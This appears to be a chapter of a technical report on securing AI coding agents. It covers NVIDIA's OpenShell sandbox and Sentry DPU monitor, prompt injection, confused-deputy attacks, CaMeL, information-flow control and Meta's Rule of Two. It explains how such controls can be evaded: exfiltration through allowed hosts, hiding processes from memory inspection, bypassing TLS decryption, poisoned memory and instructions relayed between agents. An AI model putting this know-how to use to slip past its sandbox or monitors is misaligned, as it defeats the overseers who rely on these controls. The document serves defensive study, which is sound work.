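A proof that a policy is within its ceiling doesn't show that the ceiling is well chosen. If Acme's security team allows every agent to post anywhere on the code-hosting site, the prover will correctly approve a policy that allows this. The proof also doesn't show that the enforcing code works. On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in OpenShell versions up to 0.0.33, both rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) describes one that could let an attacker escape from the sandbox, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes one in the interface that creates sandboxes. On an affected version, an attacker might have got past every restriction even though the policy was provably within its ceiling.

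### When the agent asks for more

Acme's list will sometimes omit a site the coding agent needs, such as one with a library's documentation. OpenShell then blocks the connection and asks the operator to approve or deny it. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes the same prompt for NemoClaw. The agent can also reason about the obstacle and propose a change to its own policy, but a person makes the final decision.

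In that case, the request comes from the part of the system that OpenShell treats as untrusted. An agent acting on a stranger's email can request access to the stranger's host and give a plausible reason for needing it. The operator may have only that reason and the host's name to base a decision on.

A mistaken approval could also leave a host open for weeks if the agent runs that long. According to NVIDIA's April page on NemoClaw, approvals remained active "for the session". In OpenShell's June documentation, an approved host is added to the running sandbox's policy and stays there through restarts until the operator destroys the sandbox.

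NVIDIA wrote in its launch post that if an agent needs constant approvals, "you're babysitting it", and Watson argues that reviewing permissions breaks down at the scale of agents. The developers propose measuring how much access a request adds. Suppose OpenShell has stopped the agent from reading one bug report. A request for that report fits a small "narrowness budget" and might need no human review. A request for every Acme repository could be within the ceiling but exceed the budget, so it would go to a reviewer.

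This would reduce the number of prompts, but the budget measures only how broad a permission is. A request for access to one path on `drop.example` is as narrow as a request can be, so only the ceiling would catch it, and only if the ceiling lists the permitted hosts. Listing them is practical for an agent that works with three services, but much harder for one that has to look things up across the web.

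### OpenShell as a reference monitor

Anderson required a monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse completely. OpenShell does best on the first requirement. Its checks are in the kernel and on the only network route, so they also cover what a test script does after the agent starts it. The exceptions come mostly from configuration, such as a sandbox that starts without Landlock or a connection that the proxy relays without inspection.

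OpenShell is well designed to resist tampering, but its record is mixed. The agent runs without administrator rights, the gateway holds the policy, and the seccomp filter blocks the usual ways of interfering with another process. The August flaws, however, were failures to resist tampering. The gateway also needs protection, because whoever controls it controls the rules. Until version 0.1.6, on 27 October, gateways could start even if the customer had not configured authentication, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*.

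Other companies' code can weaken the sandbox too. In May 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in OpenClaw's connection to OpenShell that could let an attacker read or write files outside the permitted folder. The flaws were in OpenClaw's code, although The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) placed one of them "in OpenShell". OSV's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* (2026) lists OpenClaw as the affected package for the writing flaw and gives a fixed version. NVD's *CVE-2026-44113* (2026) links to a patch in OpenClaw's repository for the reading flaw.

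OpenShell doesn't meet the third requirement, because it relies on the Linux kernel. Its proxy adds more code to decrypt traffic and interpret several protocols. A customer can reduce the dependence on a shared kernel by running each sandbox in a small virtual machine, which OpenShell supports. An attacker who compromised the virtual machine's kernel would still have to escape the virtual machine. A less demanding measure maps the sandbox's administrator account to an ordinary account on the host, so that a program that escapes has few rights there. This mapping was off by default in June, and NVIDIA hadn't verified that it works with its own software for giving sandboxes access to graphics processors.

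OpenShell is also new. Early on, NVIDIA described it as "alpha software" for one developer in one environment. By November 2026, it had joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects. It entered at the tier for experimental projects "not yet widely tested in production", according to the definition published alongside CNCF's *Building secure AI agent infrastructure with OpenShell* (2026). NVIDIA had called OpenShell broadly available in September, meaning that anyone can obtain it, but users may still have very little experience of how it fails.

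### The guarantee and its conditions

For the coding agent, OpenShell can guarantee that no program in the sandbox connects to a host that the current policy doesn't allow. This assumes an attacker who can write anything the model reads and control any code the agent runs, but can't administer the gateway or the host computer. No content filter can offer a comparable guarantee. The guarantee holds under four conditions.

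The kernel and OpenShell's code must have no flaw that the attacker can exploit. Acme can't verify this itself, but it can install updates promptly, as the Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged after the August disclosures, and use virtual machines for its riskier agents. NVIDIA's Sentry, which runs on a separate processor, is meant for cases where the kernel or OpenShell does have such a flaw.

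The agent must have no path to the outside that OpenShell doesn't check. The network namespace closes the direct routes, but a listed service might fetch pages or send messages for the agent, and so might another computer that picks up files from a folder the agent can write to. Acme has to look for such routes in its own systems, because OpenShell's policy doesn't describe them.

The policy must be correct. The prover can help with this if Acme has a sound ceiling, and OpenShell reports at startup how many file rules the kernel has accepted. Trying a few forbidden requests also helps, because a rule left in audit mode looks the same as an enforced one until a request violates it. Even a correct policy leaves the listed hosts open, and NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any of them.

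Finally, the operators must not approve every request. The guarantee covers only the current policy, and each approval changes that policy. If Acme's operators approve everything, the agent can reach any host it asks for, even though OpenShell enforces the rules correctly.

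## Monitoring agents from a separate chip: NVIDIA Sentry

OpenShell's guarantee fails if an attacker takes control of the kernel on the computer where the agent runs. The attacker can then stop OpenShell's proxy, read the credentials it holds and rewrite its logs. Conventional security software has the same weakness because it runs on the machine it protects. NVIDIA points out that an attacker who compromises the machine can tamper with such software or disable it. The operator might still receive reports, but the attacker would control their contents.

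NVIDIA's Sentry monitors agents from a separate chip, the BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), which NVIDIA (2026) described in October as "beyond the agent's reach and knowledge".

### What a DPU changes

BlueField-4 is a network card with a complete computer on it. WWT, a technology services company that works with NVIDIA, lists 64 processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and a 512-gigabyte drive. These are separate from the host, the computer the card serves, so an attacker who controls the host's kernel has no direct way to stop a program running on the card.

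Cloud providers already used DPUs to guard against hostile customers, who are in much the same position as an agent that has taken over its host. A customer who rents a whole physical server controls its operating system, so the provider can't rely on that system to keep customers apart. According to NVIDIA, providers run their own control software on the DPU instead. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, an arrangement called Astra also connects the DPU directly to the server's other network adapters, which prevents software on the host from reconfiguring them.

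A network card on its own would monitor only traffic, whereas OpenShell's kernel checks also cover files and processes. Sentry gets some of this additional coverage by reading the host's memory.

### One step of the coding agent's work

Suppose Acme runs its coding agent inside OpenShell on a server with a BlueField-4 DPU, while the model runs on other machines. In NVIDIA's design, the DPU is on the server's only path to the model, so any request the harness sends to the model has to cross it.

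A monitor between an agent and its model can read a stranger's email on its way to the model, then read the resulting tool call before the harness runs it. It can also stop the agent by blocking access to the model, because the agent can't choose another action without the model. Programs that the agent has already started could still continue.

DOCA Tower, Sentry's gateway, handles the traffic. NVIDIA built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy, as part of DOCA, its software platform for BlueField. Programs on the host don't need to be configured to use Tower, so they can't bypass it by ignoring their settings. Most of their traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Tower ends the encrypted connection on the DPU, reads the request, and checks it against rules for Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine that OpenShell also uses.

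DOCA Argus examines the host's memory, which the DPU can read without help from any program on the host. Because raw memory is a long series of numbers, Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel and uses a map for that version to find the kernel's records. From these it works out which processes are running, which libraries they have loaded, and which files and connections they have open.

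Argus compares the SHA-256 hash of each program with the expected hash. The hash is a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Argus also compares the workload's activity with a profile of its normal behaviour. It classifies its findings as events, which provide background, or alerts, which call for investigation or a response.

Sentry can combine both kinds of information in one rule. For example, it could refuse a connection to the code-hosting site if the request came from a container (a packaged application with its own files) whose hash was not on Acme's approved list.

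Specialised AI models also classify the agent's communications to detect behavioural drift, such as an agent searching the mailbox for passwords when its task is to fix an export bug. A model can work inline, where the request waits until the model has classified it, or out of band, where the request proceeds while the model examines it.

If Sentry detects a violation, it can quarantine the agent. WWT describes two ways to do this with DOCA. The DPU can stop the workload's network traffic, and a companion product called DOCA Vault can block the workload's requests for files. Vault controls networked storage that the DPU presents to the host as a local drive, so it would not control a drive connected directly to the host. The DPU also keeps tamper-evident records, which investigators could use even if an attacker had altered the host's logs.

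### Rules, hashes and models

Sentry's checks provide different kinds of assurance, although NVIDIA sells them as one product.

| Part of Sentry | What it checks | Assurance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network rules | Destinations and requests, against a policy | Enforced rule | The policy allows a harmful request |
| Software hashes | Programs, against an approved list | Exact match, and an enforced rule if a mismatch blocks something | An approved program does something harmful |
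| Behaviour profiles | Current activity, against normal activity | Measured detection rate | Harmful activity looks normal, or harmless activity looks strange |
| Classifying models | The content of communications | Measured detection rate | An attacker words a message to mislead the model |
| Records on the DPU | Past activity | Evidence after the fact | The harm has already happened |

The network rules give the strongest assurance, and they remain in force if OpenShell fails. But if Acme copies its OpenShell policy to Sentry, it also copies any mistakes in that policy, so Sentry does not protect against a badly written rule.

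A matching hash is excellent evidence that a program is the approved one, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. But a coding agent spends much of its time writing new scripts, and the program that runs Python scripts has the same hash whether a script tests the export function or copies the payroll system's code. Argus also examines the arguments that start a program, but these may show only the script's name.

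Behaviour profiles have a related problem. NVIDIA reasons that containers started from the same image should behave consistently. That is plausible for a service that does one job all day, but a coding agent may run different commands for every bug. NVIDIA's examples of suspicious activity include starting bash, the standard Linux program for typing commands, which many coding agents do constantly. Acme would have to relax that check or put up with the alarms.

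The classifying models can miss attacks for the same reasons other content filters do. An attacker on the host cannot switch them off because they run outside it, but the attacker still writes some of the text they read. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a detection rate or a false positive rate for them.

False positives matter more when an alarm triggers an automatic quarantine. NVIDIA says that one rack of its Vera processors can support more than 11,000 agent environments at once. If each agent took a step every ten seconds, the rack would produce nearly four million steps an hour. A model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those steps would trigger about 4,000 quarantines an hour. An operator would probably reserve automatic quarantine for agents that break a rule and send most of the models' alarms to a person or a slower check.

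### What "in milliseconds" measures

NVIDIA's press release, as Gibson reported it, claimed that if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". On its cybersecurity page, NVIDIA says more carefully that Sentry responds to "detected threats" in milliseconds. An AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post on the reference architecture also refers to detected violations. Without that qualifier, the press release could be read to mean that no violation lasts longer than milliseconds.

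The period during which an agent can do harm has two parts:

exposure = time until detection + time from detection to quarantine

The claim covers only the second part. The first depends on which check finds the problem.

| What the agent does | What might detect it | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts an unlisted host | A network rule, before Tower forwards the request | No data has reached the host |
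| Starts an unapproved program | A hash check in memory | The program may already be running |
| Posts private code in a public Acme repository | A model working out of band | The code may already be public |
| Gradually collects more data than its task needs | Possibly nothing | The clock may never start |

In the first case, the network rule has already prevented the harm, and a fast quarantine only stops the agent from trying something else. In the third, the loss depends mostly on the delay before detection. Suppose the model takes one second to reach a verdict, as a small general model did when Delaunay timed short structured answers. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry 125 megabytes in that time, which may be all of Acme's private code. A quarantine that takes another five milliseconds adds only 0.6 megabytes, so making it ten times faster would hardly reduce the loss.

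Working inline removes that gap because the request can't leave before the verdict. It also delays every step, a problem NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX hardware addresses. NVIDIA says the hardware can run larger safety models within existing response-time limits and check every action before it runs, but those models can still reach the wrong verdict.

Speed is valuable against an attack that spreads. If a compromised agent starts probing other servers, a quarantine within milliseconds of the first alert could contain it long before a person has read that alert. NVIDIA's claim is plausible for the quarantine step, since dropping a workload's traffic only requires changing the rules in a network card.

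### The conditions

Sentry can inspect only what crosses the DPU. NVIDIA's statement about the only path to the model covers just one kind of system, the Vera Rubin POD. Two agents on the same server can exchange messages without using the network. WWT notes that traffic between AI processors over NVIDIA's NVLink connections or over InfiniBand networks doesn't pass through BlueField-4, although Argus can collect some information about InfiniBand from the host's memory. This is compatible with Astra's claim that the DPU "controls all network I/O", because the DPU can set the rules for another adapter without reading the data that passes through it.

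Running the model on the same machine as the agent creates a similar gap. If Acme let a developer run both on a laptop, requests to the model would never reach a network card. Acme also has to make sure that its servers have no outside connection that bypasses the DPU.

Tower must decrypt the traffic. The agent's programs must therefore accept the certificate that Tower presents in place of the real site's, but some programs accept only the certificate they expect. Acme can block those programs or let their traffic through unread. BlueField can still apply rules about addresses and ports to encrypted traffic, but it can't distinguish reading a repository from posting in one. An agent could also encrypt a file before uploading it, and the file would still be unreadable after Tower decrypted the connection.

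How much of an agent's reasoning a monitor can see also depends on the model provider. One of NVIDIA's principles for the platform is to give agents more authority as their reasoning becomes more visible. Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning or none of it, so a monitor between the agent and the model can't read the full reasoning.

Decryption on the DPU may slow the traffic too. NVIDIA advertises enforcement of network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second, but checking an address takes much less work than decrypting a request and evaluating its contents. Tetrate, which sells software based on Envoy, found that encryption competed with policy checks for the same processor cores on the older BlueField-3, so it modified Envoy to move encryption to dedicated hardware. NVIDIA says BlueField-4 has six times its predecessor's computing power, which should help,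 but a customer would need to measure the speed with decryption and every rule switched on.

The host's memory must also be reliable. NVIDIA calls it "the authoritative source of truth for system activity" and says that Argus's detection remains intact even if the operating system is compromised. Argus would keep running, but an attacker who controls the kernel can change the records it reads. Rootkits, programs that conceal an intrusion, have long hidden processes by removing them from the kernel's lists. Comparing several records makes this harder, because the attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. A process that starts and ends between two readings might also escape notice.

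Finally, Acme has to trust the DPU's software and the people who administer it. Tower reads decrypted traffic, including any real access token that OpenShell has substituted for the agent's placeholder. On a rented server, the cloud provider runs the DPU, so its administrators may be able to read that traffic or change the rules. An attacker who got into the provider's control system could do the same to many customers at once.

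WWT overstates the protection when it writes that a compromise of the host "cannot reach" the BlueField domain. Tower has to interpret traffic from the agent, and Argus has to interpret memory that an attacker may have altered, so a flaw in either could let the attacker into that domain. Kerravala recalled that Wiz Research, a security research group, disclosed a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in 2025 that let code escape from a container. That flaw was in different software, but it shows that NVIDIA's security boundaries can contain serious mistakes.

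Sentry therefore moves trust to another computer, with its own operating system, proxy and rule engine. Together these are probably still too large for people to analyse the whole monitor, as Anderson requires. But an attacker who starts inside the agent's sandbox must defeat two separate systems, unless they share a flaw or an administrator's password.

### Attestation and confidential computing

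Acme can check part of the DPU's condition from a distance, using attestation. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. The hardware calculates a hash of the software as it loads.
2. Acme's checking program sends the hardware a random number.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the number with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The checking program verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

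The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. If the check succeeds, Acme has strong evidence that the DPU loaded the expected version of its software, but the check would not detect an attack that altered the software in memory afterwards.

WWT also mentions an "attestation-to-token pattern" that works with companies' identity management systems. In such a design, an agent would receive credentials only after its environment had passed the check, so a server running unexpected software would get no access token.

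Confidential computing uses attestation for a different purpose. NVIDIA defines confidential computing as protecting models and data while in use, inside hardware-based *trusted execution environments*. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for virtual machines. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the customer can require an attestation before sending any secrets. NVIDIA extends the protection to its graphics processors, so a model can run on them without exposing its data to the host.

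If Acme ran its agent in a rented data centre, these products would make it much harder for the provider's staff to read its private code. They would not stop the agent from publishing that code, and they may interfere with Sentry, because Argus reads a workload's memory from outside and confidential computing is designed to prevent that. A customer who wants both should ask NVIDIA how much of the memory Argus can still read.

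In 2025, TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract secrets that Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's protections depend on. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are outside their threat model.

### What was available by December 2026

Mascellino reported at the September launch that Sentry is an optional layer of the Open Agent Safety Platform. According to NVIDIA's cybersecurity page, customers can use OpenShell without BlueField or Vera processors. A company that says it uses the platform may therefore have no hardware monitor.

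The hardware comes with NVIDIA's newest systems. According to WWT, each Vera Rubin NVL72 compute tray contains one BlueField-4 alongside two Vera processors and four Rubin graphics processors. A company with older servers can't get the same protection by installing software.

By December, NVIDIA listed Sentry among its products, but there was little evidence of its use. The adopters in NVIDIA's 1 December announcement had adopted OpenShell, and NVIDIA does not appear to have named a customer that runs Sentry in production. In its October account, NVIDIA invited developers to "experiment" with the underlying DOCA software. Some related parts were at an early stage in mid-2026. WWT was still calling its version of DOCA Vault a proof of concept, and CrowdStrike was "actively exploring" how to bring data from Argus into its own security platform.

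No independent test of Sentry appears to be public, and the available performance figures come from NVIDIA. The company claims that Sentry detects threats "up to 1,000x faster" than other methods that install nothing on the host, and that it lets a server run up to 20% more agents. Neither figure measures how many violations Sentry catches.

A useful test would give the testers control of the host's kernel, since Sentry is meant for that situation. They could then try to hide a process from Argus, send data around Tower and interfere with the DPU. For each attempt, they would need to record how long detection took, how much data had left by then, and how much time passed between the alert and the quarantine.

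## Why a permitted action can still be the wrong one

OpenShell and Sentry can both stop Acme's coding agent from contacting a host that isn't on the list. Their network rules don't help if a stranger's email persuades the agent to post private code in one of Acme's own public repositories, because the policy allows the agent to post there. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone else gets it to use its legitimate authority for their own purposes.

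### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. That directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the compiler wrote the debugging output there and overwrote the records.

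The operating system had checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and it did. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the customer. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file.

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. Customers would have no capability for the billing records, so they couldn't pass one to the compiler.

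Acme's agent also acts for more than one party. It uses Acme's access token, but text from both the developer and strangers influences what it does. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and neither training nor labelling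 parts of the text can create one.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He recommends fixed limits on what a system can do, and tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument shows that there is no guarantee, but not how often models fail. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases with planted instructions, and GPT-5.5 carried out none of the instructions, even without a defence. They caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work, since a large public competition had found successful attacks against every leading model tested.

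### The same request for two different reasons

Suppose a developer asks the agent to open a public issue telling customers about the export bug. In another run, a stranger's email tells the agent to open an issue in the same repository and paste in code from the payroll system.

| | Issue the developer wanted | Issue the stranger induced |
|---|---|---|
| Program | `/usr/bin/codehost` | `/usr/bin/codehost` |
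| Host and port | `api.codehost.example`, 443 | `api.codehost.example`, 443 |
| Method and path | `POST /repos/acme/app/issues` | `POST /repos/acme/app/issues` |
| Credential | Acme's token | Acme's token |
| OpenShell's decision | Allow | Allow |
| Content | A description of the bug | Payroll code |
| Source of the idea | The developer | A stranger's email |

Only the last two rows differ, and OpenShell's rules use neither. Acme can reduce the risk by giving the agent narrower permissions for each task, in the spirit of Hardy's capabilities. An agent only fixing code in a private repository doesn't need to post in a public one, and an agent writing a public notice doesn't need to read the payroll system. But some tasks require the agent to both read private information and post publicly, and then a narrower list of hosts and paths won't allow one request while blocking the other.

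### Two critics and NVIDIA's reply

The security company Trend Micro raised a related problem in March 2026, soon after NVIDIA launched OpenShell. Agents can pass work to one another through MCP, the protocol that connects them to tools. If Acme's support agent could contact a billing agent, OpenShell would allow the traffic without inspecting the agents' messages. An instruction hidden in a tool's description could then spread from agent to agent. Trend Micro called this a limit of scope rather than a design flaw, and compared expecting OpenShell to stop such instructions with expecting a network firewall to prevent SQL injection.

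OpenShell has since closed part of this gap. In June, the contributor krishicks (2026) proposed rules for the individual calls inside such traffic. With the tool rules in the September policy format, Acme could let the support agent look up an invoice but not issue a refund. A poisoned reply would still reach the agent, however.

Trend Micro also wrote that NemoClaw offers "zero defense" against poisoned memory. Some agents keep notes between sessions. A stranger's email might lead Acme's agent to record that customer logs belong in a public repository, and the agent might act on that note weeks later, when the email is no longer in its context. A policy can make the notes read-only, but that also stops the agent from saving anything it learns.

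In April, *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) reported a test by Lasso Security in which data left NemoClaw's sandbox through channels the policy allowed. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios were outside its vulnerability disclosure programme, and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl disagreed, because the sandbox hadn't limited the impact of these attacks.

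Pearl and NVIDIA mostly agree on the facts. Pearl accepts that OpenShell enforced its rules correctly, and NVIDIA warns that data can leave through permitted hosts. OpenShell limits an attacker to those hosts, but one is enough if the attacker can read what arrives there. Pearl tested an early alpha version after making four changes to its setup by hand, so the result is weak evidence of how easily an attack would work on a current version. It is better evidence of the general problem, which follows from the design.

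Trend Micro and Lasso both sell security products and benefit if customers conclude that a sandbox isn't enough, so the alternatives they recommend deserve a close look.

### Judging what an action means

Trend Micro recommends a layer that inspects the "semantic action", meaning what the agent is doing, before a tool runs. Pearl similarly complains that a fixed list of permissions doesn't show what an agent is trying to accomplish. Such a product might compare the developer's request with the agent's next action and block the action if it doesn't fit the request. It could catch the payroll code in the public issue, which a rule about hosts can't.

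Deciding whether an action fits a request is a judgement about text. A product that makes this judgement is a classifier with more context than an ordinary content filter, and it still misses some wrong actions and flags some right ones. It may also read text that an attacker wrote, and most published filters failed against attackers who adapted to them.

False alarms add up over a long task. If the product wrongly blocks a share f of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that a task of n steps finishes without a false alarm is

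(1 − f)ⁿ

If the check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, only 13% of 200-step tasks would finish uninterrupted. At 0.1%, 82% would. Real errors tend to cluster, so some tasks would run smoothly while others stopped repeatedly. A company could reserve the check for a few consequential actions, such as posting in public, where an occasional false alarm does less harm than a leak. That would be a useful extra layer, but it would give Acme a measured detection rate rather than a guarantee.

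### Tracking where data came from

Another approach is to track where a text came from and ignore what it means. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the reason: "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". For example, an email address is harmless text, but a stranger shouldn't be able to choose the address Acme's agent sends a file to.

This approach, *information-flow control*, gives each piece of data two labels, which *SPA* (2026) traces to classic work on computer security. The integrity label records whether the data is trustworthy enough to influence a sensitive action. The confidentiality label records who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, x₁ to xₙ, software works out the labels of the result:

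- The result is trusted only if every source is trusted.
- The people who may read it are those who may read every source: R(result) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) illustrates the second rule with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval. The software checks this by comparing two lists, so clever wording can't change the result.

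The labels are designed to err on the side of caution, so the software blocks the agent's reply to Marco even if it contains no sales figures. Schneider's result implies that some false alarms of this kind are unavoidable, because the software observes only one run.

This caution means that once the model that chooses the coding agent's actions reads one stranger's email, every later action counts as untrusted, because the email may have influenced it. Acme would then have to approve almost everything the agent does. A practical system therefore has to let the agent use the email without showing it to the model that chooses the actions.

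### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with short programs like the one below, adapted to Acme.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to summarise the newest crash report from the support mailbox in an issue in Acme's app repository.

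1. A *privileged model* receives the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
email = search_mail("crash", newest=True)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this crash report", email)
create_issue(repo="acme/app", body=summary)
```

2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email in a variable, with tags for its source and permitted readers.
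3. On the second line, a *quarantined model* reads the email and writes a summary. This model has no tools. The interpreter records that the summary came from the email.
4. Before running the third line, the interpreter applies Acme's policy for `create_issue`. The policy is itself a small program that examines the tags. The repository's name came from the developer's request, so it is trusted. The summary came from a stranger, so the policy might allow it in a private repository and require approval for a public one.

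If the email contains an instruction to fetch the payroll code, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can only return text. The privileged model has already written the program, which has no line that reads the payroll system.

The tags address a weakness that remains after the two models are separated. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in an email and send him a document. An attacker who wrote part of the email could get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the agent, following its plan, would send the document there. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the email, so a policy can require approval unless the address is already known. Tymshare's compiler had no comparable record of whose authority was behind a file name.

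The resulting guarantee is that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan. It can still influence which branch runs if the developer's request calls for a choice. The guarantee assumes that the request is trustworthy, that the interpreter tracks every dependency and that Acme has written its policies correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when an untrusted value determines which branch runs.

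Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out other gaps. A program that repeats a harmless request a secret number of times reveals the number to anyone who can count the requests. A summary can also pass an attacker's instruction to the person who reads it. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, propose additions to CaMeL, including filters for the user's request and the agent's output. Those filters would have their own error rates.

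### What CaMeL costs

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites these figures, while Tallam and Miller cite a 2025 figure of 67%. At 77%, the user loses about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended agent would have completed.

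CaMeL can lower task completion more on other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its plan before seeing any data. This especially hinders coding agents, which often can't tell which file to open until they have read an error message. A plan can include alternatives, but only ones the model anticipates.

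The same study found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents under a coordinator and measured how often planted instructions succeeded. They also tested an extension called multi-CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
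| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every attack that got past the individual agents, the coordinator copied text from a tool into its message to a specialist, and the specialist treated the whole message as a request from its user. Trend Micro has raised a similar concern about agents passing on poisoned instructions. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

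The attacks were fixed, so the zeros are weaker evidence than the argument from the design. The researchers also ran the tests without policies on tool arguments, so the table measures only the separation of plans from data. Ilia Shumailov, who helped develop CaMeL and now works at AI Sequrity Company, took part in the study.

### A monitor tested on small models

Aljumaily and colleagues tested simpler controls in November 2026. They built 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools and used two open models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They ran 156 attacks on each model with each defence. The strongest monitor gave the agent only the permissions its current task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

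| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Careful checks on tool arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the current task only | 1% | 8% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a detector | 10% | 0% |

All the attacks that succeeded against the strongest monitor involved the same task. The agent had to write a report on a pressure reading, and the planted text led it to write a false report. The user had asked for the report, so narrower permissions couldn't have prevented this.

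The monitor also helped when there was no attack. The smaller model completed 50% of harmless tasks without a defence and 71% with the monitor, because the monitor blocked unauthorised actions that the model attempted by mistake.

The study is less informative about taint tracking, which marks a session as untrusted once the agent has read outside data. Aljumaily and colleagues tested this only in a simulation, where a person had to approve even fairly minor actions in a marked session. Against a fully compromised model, adding this review to the monitor reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. With the review but no monitor, the simulated attacker always succeeded eventually by repeating its requests.

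Those results depend on assumptions about how often reviewers make mistakes and how reliably the software tracks untrusted data. The simulation assumed that 40% of harmless tasks involved outside data, and it produced 0.57 approval requests per harmless task. Acme's agent reads strangers' text in nearly every task, so its developers could expect more requests per task.

The experiments with real models were also limited, because both models are far smaller than those companies usually choose for demanding agents, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defences. The lack of adaptation matters most for the detector, which stopped every attack on the larger model but might do much worse against someone who tried to evade it. The strongest monitor had an advantage because its permissions matched the test's definition of an authorised action. A real company would have to write those permissions itself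 and would probably make mistakes.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply a much simpler rule when it designs an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in any session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

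Stealing data through prompt injection usually requires an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. Acme's coding agent meets all three conditions because it reads strangers' emails, has access to private code and posts on the code-hosting site. Acme could reduce the risk by removing any one of these abilities.

| Property to remove | What Acme would change | What Acme would lose |
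|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The agent reads only bug reports written by staff | Someone has to rewrite customers' reports, and public libraries still count as outside text |
| Private data | The agent works only on public code, without secrets | It can't fix the private product |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent prepares a fix and a person uploads it | Every upload waits for a person |

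The third option probably suits Acme best, because many software companies already review code before accepting it. An agent may also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches on the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

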